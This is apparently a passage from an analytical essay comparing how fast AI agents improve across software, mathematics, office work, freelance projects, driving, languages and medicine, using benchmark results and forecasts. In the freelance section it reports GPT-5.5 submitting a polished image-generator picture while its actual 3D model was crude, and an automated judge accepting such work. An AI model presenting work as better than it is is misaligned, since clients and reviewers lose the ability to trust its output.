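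| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 | Wait until that limit reaches 2 h 17 min |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | none |
| 80% | 25 min | 7 months |
| 90% | 9 min | 11 months |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 24 months |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the figures in minutes are out of date, but the delays are still a useful rough guide. By this calculation, moving from 50% to 99% reliability takes about two years. That delay matters a lot for an employer's plans but little for a forecast of the next few decades.

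The 99% row is by far the least reliable, because it extends the curve well beyond the data. A few faulty tasks in the set would keep every model below 99%. The curve also predicts failure from task length alone, but GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of a given length and always failed at others.

Rare tasks are especially important when a company needs high reliability. If 5% of its tasks are rare and its agent fails half of them, the agent can succeed on at most 97.5% of all tasks, even if it never fails a routine one. Reaching 99% would require success on at least 80% of the rare tasks. The company could instead give the rare tasks to people and the rest to the agent, if someone can tell in advance which tasks are rare. That is easy when the code is in COBOL, but difficult when a Python function looks ordinary and contains an unexplained rule.

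An agent that often fails can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task would take a person three hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. If somebody can reliably check the result in 15 minutes and has to do the task from scratch when it is wrong, the average time is

0.25 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 1.9 hours

That is a speed-up of about 1.6. If checking takes two hours because nobody remembers what the program is supposed to do, the average is 3.6 hours and delegation wastes time. Delegation breaks even when checking takes 46% of the three hours, or about 83 minutes. Poor documentation can therefore hold back automation even when it doesn't lower an agent's chance of success.

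### Two forecasts for the remaining work

Demirer and colleagues associate the bottleneck view with economists such as Charles Jones and Daron Acemoglu. On this view, tasks depend on one another, so even fully automating some of them produces only a limited gain in output. If this holds for software, rare and poorly documented tasks would make up a growing share of the hours people still work and of what software costs. For example, people who understand an old payroll system would become more valuable as the software around it gets cheaper.

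The opposing view is that AI will keep exceeding cautious forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR, has moved towards this view after underestimating AI more than once. In January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied that the longest 50% horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave about a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours.

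After Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December. By then, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though Cotra notes that such tasks were very well specified.

Cotra's forecast looked too low within two months, which is a good reason not to assume that a current weakness is permanent. But one person's forecasts can't show that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress, and Cotra made this one by extending a trend, not by assuming that hard tasks would hold AI back. It is even weaker evidence about rare work, because Cotra's examples came with detailed specifications.

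The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra forecast what agents can do, while Jones and Acemoglu write about output. Agents could keep beating forecasts on benchmarks while releases rise by only 30%. OpenAI accepts the bottleneck argument and still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Forecasts differ on how long a bottleneck lasts. If forecasters keep underestimating AI, agents should soon get much better at tasks such as OpenAI's serving code, and each plateau in the overall speed-up should be short. Early signs of this have appeared in research ideas, which many people expected to remain a human strength. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The same researchers still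 complained about agents' judgement.

As routine work gets cheaper, developers also have more reason to speed up the rare tasks that remain, for instance by collecting COBOL code and building tests for old systems. In a 100-hour job where rare tasks take 20 hours, doubling the speed of those tasks saves 10 hours. That is 10% of the original job, but about 36% of the 28 hours left once agents have taken over the rest. This incentive makes it more likely that automation will come late rather than never to rare tasks whose rules survive in code or documents. If only a retired clerk remembers a rule, the incentive mainly raises what a company would pay to find the clerk.

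## Whether the pattern holds outside software

Scarce training data, silent errors and unwritten knowledge occur together in a COBOL payroll system, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Other kinds of work combine them differently. An open problem in mathematics has no existing solution to learn from, but a computer can check a proof. The same question can be asked in Yoruba and English, though far less text exists in Yoruba. A rare disease may still have several pages in a textbook. A freelance animation job is ordinary work, but no program can reliably tell whether the client would accept the result.

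### Growth rates across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) was the first systematic attempt to compare rates of improvement. METR used public scores from nine existing benchmarks and ran almost no new experiments. It estimated how long the tasks take people and calculated 50% time horizons much as it had for software. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success rates fall with task length as steeply as they do on its software tasks. For self-driving, it used data on Tesla's cars and a different method.

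| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use was far behind the leading group but improving about as fast. The gap was fiftyfold, or 5.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling is a delay of just under two years. METR gives the same estimate. Self-driving improved slowly, doubling every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months at four months per doubling.

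Rarity doesn't explain the weakness in computer use, since filling in a form is a very common task. METR suggests clumsiness as a possible cause. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Models have since become better at this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for Sol. OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks from the original, so its scores can't be used to extend METR's trend line.

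A major weakness of the comparison is that nearly all the benchmarks are easy to score automatically, so they can't show what happens when mistakes are hard to detect. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and that computer use was the only field in the set with short horizons. One field isn't enough to establish that weak fields generally catch up. In its later account of time horizons, METR stands by the main conclusion and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

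In some domains, task length also doesn't predict difficulty well. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Because accuracy falls so slowly with video length, extrapolating gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what the model can do.

### Mathematics: new problems, checkable proofs

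FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original math problems with known but unpublished answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the hardest group. If AI could solve only problems it had seen before, it should do badly on FrontierMath.

The pattern doesn't hold outside software. Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. On Tier 4, which has only about 40 problems, Sol scored 83.0%, missing about seven, and Astra scored 97.6%, missing one.

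The rise over the whole year is harder to measure because the test changed. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record with 50% on the first three tiers and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. If all of these errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score before June would have been 58%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would have been about 86% of that maximum. The true effect was probably smaller, since not every error spoils an answer. Scores on the corrected version are safer to compare. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 and 88% for Fable 5, so progress was rapid even without the correction.

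OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, but there is no sign that this access explains GPT-5.4 Pro's scores. In the first three tiers, the model did better on the problems OpenAI could see than on those it couldn't (52% against 42%), but in Tier 4 it did worse on them (25% against 55%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Open problems are a stricter test because they have no existing answer that could leak. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. In September, OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Julia Stadlmann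 had recently lowered that bound to 240 from 246, where it had stood for more than a decade.

Announcements like these show that AI can solve problems nobody has solved before, but not how often it succeeds. Companies announce successes and seldom list failures, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős*, citing the mathematician Terence Tao. Their benchmark was designed to measure the success rate. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

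Astra solved 3% of the conjectures, which is two of them. The other four models solved none.

That result soon became an outdated guide to what AI can do with more resources. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count includes solutions with any budget and any amount of human help, so it isn't a success rate for a model. But these problems had been open for years, and Bloom had picked them for their difficulty.

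Rarity alone evidently doesn't prevent AI from solving a problem, probably because a new problem doesn't necessarily require a new skill. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. In the quantization model, the frequency of the skills is what matters, and mathematicians have published the standard techniques thousands of times. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on were obscure and needed only routine adaptations, although the unit distance conjecture was well known and needed more than that.

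Missing documentation was the main obstacle for models writing Cangjie, but it doesn't seem to be in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents the text of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier benchmark of open conjectures about number sequences, access to these papers had made no difference to accuracy.

The computer check plays the same part as the byte-for-byte comparison in game decompilation, since a model can't pass with a proof that only looks right. But models can also write good proofs when people judge them. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own research without publishing the answers. Four AI systems attempted them, thirty expert referees graded the results, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. This shows that a model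 can write a good proof without having to pass a computer check on that task. It doesn't show that checks are unnecessary, because the problems had short solutions and the systems may have learned from computer-checked proofs in training.

Astra scored 97.6% on one set of new, checkable problems and 3% on another, and neither frequency nor visible errors accounts for the difference. Part of it may come from having to write proofs in Lean, which sometimes requires rebuilding standard results that its library lacks, but most of it is probably that some problems are much harder. Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a separate collection of 50 unsolved problems, added a "human + AI" category in September after people solved several of them by actively directing AI. When a team solved one of these, a long-standing question in group theory, an author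 said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two benchmarks of ordinary paid work give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, but on 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

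*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to concierges. All are occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, and they are the largest of these by total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. An expert in the occupation compares a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

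*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on projects that freelancers had already been paid to do. The team hired 358 freelancers, mostly to buy samples of their past work, and kept 240 projects after checking that the instructions and files were complete. They excluded physical work, projects that involve talking to people, and anything their reviewers couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Many of the remaining projects involve 3D models, animation, architecture or audio. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

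| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Completed freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The freelance projects take four times as long on average, but that may not explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on them doesn't fall as human time rises. If anything, it rises slightly. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. The Center therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

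Missing information can't explain much of the gap either, because both benchmarks supply everything the worker needs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suggest the type of output as an explanation, since models are generally weaker with images, video and sound than with text. They also note that the agents had to use free programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD, because Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the test machines.

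Agents' difficulty noticing visual errors may explain much of the rest. They are poor at checking a 3D model, which requires opening it in the right program, rotating it and noticing faults such as a misshapen wall. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human reviewers and tuned it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. An agent that misses such faults when judging another model's work will probably miss them in its own.

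GDPval has more direct evidence that exposing mistakes helps. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. In the retry formula, inspecting the images raises the chance of noticing a failure. However, 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%, so looking at a mistake wasn't always enough to fix it.

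Unwritten standards are a separate problem. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading each project against a checklist, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional work. Similarly, a maintainer may reject code that passes its tests.

### What the tasks leave out

Both benchmarks leave out much of what makes office work hard to delegate. GDPval excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues. Experts rated 89% of its tasks as well specified, whereas requests from managers are often less clear.

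Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by shortening the instructions to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions no longer explained where to find particular data, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Some of that context was still in the attached files, so the test is closer to a task where the information must be found in existing documents than to one where only a retired employee knows it.

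APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, gives agents too much information rather than too little. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and agents have to find the relevant documents among unrelated and half-finished files. In February 2026 the top score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, although the APEX-Agents tasks take people only about two hours. The disorganized files may explain part of the gap, but the benchmark's creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the gap doesn't show how much the files alone lower scores.

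A model with a high GDPval score also saves less time than the score suggests. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person, but the speed-up was only 1.12-fold once Patwardhan and colleagues counted the time spent reviewing its work and redoing rejected attempts. With the same review time, GPT-5.5's score would imply a speed-up of about 2.4-fold. Even a model that never failed couldn't exceed 3.7-fold, because each attempt would still take 109 minutes to review.

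### Fast growth from a low start

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter that dates the new results to July, gives 16.1%.) Whether this is faster or slower than the progress on GDPval depends on the scale:

| Scale | GDPval, 47.6% to 84.9% | Remote Labor Index, 2.5% to 15.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 37 | 13 |
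| Share of failures removed | 71% | 14% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.8 | 2.0 |

AI's scores on the two benchmarks improved by about the same amount in log-odds, even though AI is excellent at one and still fails most of the other. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 is a later model than GPT-5.5, whose gain on the freelance projects was about 1.0. Also, a 2.5% success rate on 240 projects is only six successes, so chance alone could move the figure of 2.0 by about 0.9 in either direction.

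The test conditions improved as well. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. Some of the sixfold rise therefore comes from better test conditions. Fable 5 still scored about twice the 8.3% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved with the same kind of set-up, so the model itself probably accounts for a large part of the rise.

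Newer models don't always do better on office tasks. OpenAI gave Astra targeted training for professional work, and it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with Sol's 18.1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a smaller rise, from 60% to 69%, on its own version of that test. On its adaptation of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, which corresponds to winning about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower because it stopped too early, not because it had lost any ability.

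### Languages and diseases

The amount of text in a human language is analogous to the number of public projects in a programming language. The cleanest test of frequency's effect would give several generations of models the same questions in English and in a language such as Yoruba, and see whether the gap in scores shrinks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index built from one set of questions across 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. The test would need separate scores for each language, because the overall index can't show whether Yoruba is catching up.

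This index also uses multiple-choice questions, so a model has to understand Yoruba but not write it. Models read COBOL much better than they write it, and the same could easily be true of a language with few books.

In medicine, too, average scores hide performance on rare cases. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical questions, Sol scored 60.5% and Astra 63.4%. Suppose 5% of the questions concerned rare diseases. Raising the score on those from 30% to 80% would add 2.5 points to the average, nearly all of the 2.9-point gain. But better answers to ordinary questions could also account for the whole gain, with no change on rare diseases. We therefore can't tell from the overall scores whether AI is closing a gap between rare and common diseases.

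In medicine, too, rarity can mean that a disease affects few people or that little has been written about it. Doctors like to publish reports of unusual patients, so a disease can be much more common in the literature than among patients. A model could describe such a disease accurately and still diagnose it badly, because diagnosis also depends on how likely the disease is. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and its typical symptoms appear in 90% of those who have it and 1% of everyone else. Fewer than one in a hundred people with the symptoms have the disease. A model that always diagnosed it would score perfectly on a test made up only of people with the disease, but would be wrong about almost everyone in a clinic. A fair comparison needs patients with and without the disease in realistic proportions, or at least a count of false alarms alongside correct diagnoses.

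### Sorting the fields

Leaving aside languages and diseases, where these averages can't separate the explanations, the other fields sort roughly as follows:

| Field | Level | Rate of improvement | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics with known answers | Near the maximum | Very fast | Familiar techniques, checkable answers |
| Office tasks with full instructions | High | Fast | The instructions supply the context |
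| Operating a computer | Low in 2025 | About as fast as software | A basic skill was missing |
| Freelance design and media | Low | Fast, from a very low start | Mistakes are hard for agents to see |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | Slow | None fits well |

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that rarity is not a barrier in itself. The best evidence that the visibility of errors matters comes from freelance design, but if hidden errors slowed improvement, the log-odds of success there should have risen more slowly than on GDPval, and they did not clearly do so. The evidence better fits the simple retry formula, in which hidden errors lower the level of success without slowing its growth.

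Self-driving is the hardest field to fit to the pattern. Driving is common, mistakes are often obvious, and Tesla has worked on the problem for years, yet METR found the slowest growth there. One possible reason is that the common situations are already solved. To go twice as long between failures, a car has to halve its failure rate, and the remaining failures increasingly come from rare situations. If so, rare situations slow progress even within a routine task. The slow growth could also reflect METR's different method for cars, or cautious engineering in a field where errors kill people.

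Reading printed music also fits the pattern poorly, but for the opposite reason. It is a specialised skill, yet scores for transcribing string quartets rose from 0.19 out of 1 with Sol to 0.84 with Astra. A jump that size suggests targeted training, but Astra is also much better than Sol at finding things on a screen, so better vision in general could explain some of the gain. The published scores don't separate the two effects.

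None of these fields has a measured rate of AI improvement on tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge. Nearly every benchmark here supplies the necessary information, and the one experiment that removed some of it tested only GPT-5. GPT-5 performed worse with the context missing, but the experiment can't show whether the drop is smaller for later models.
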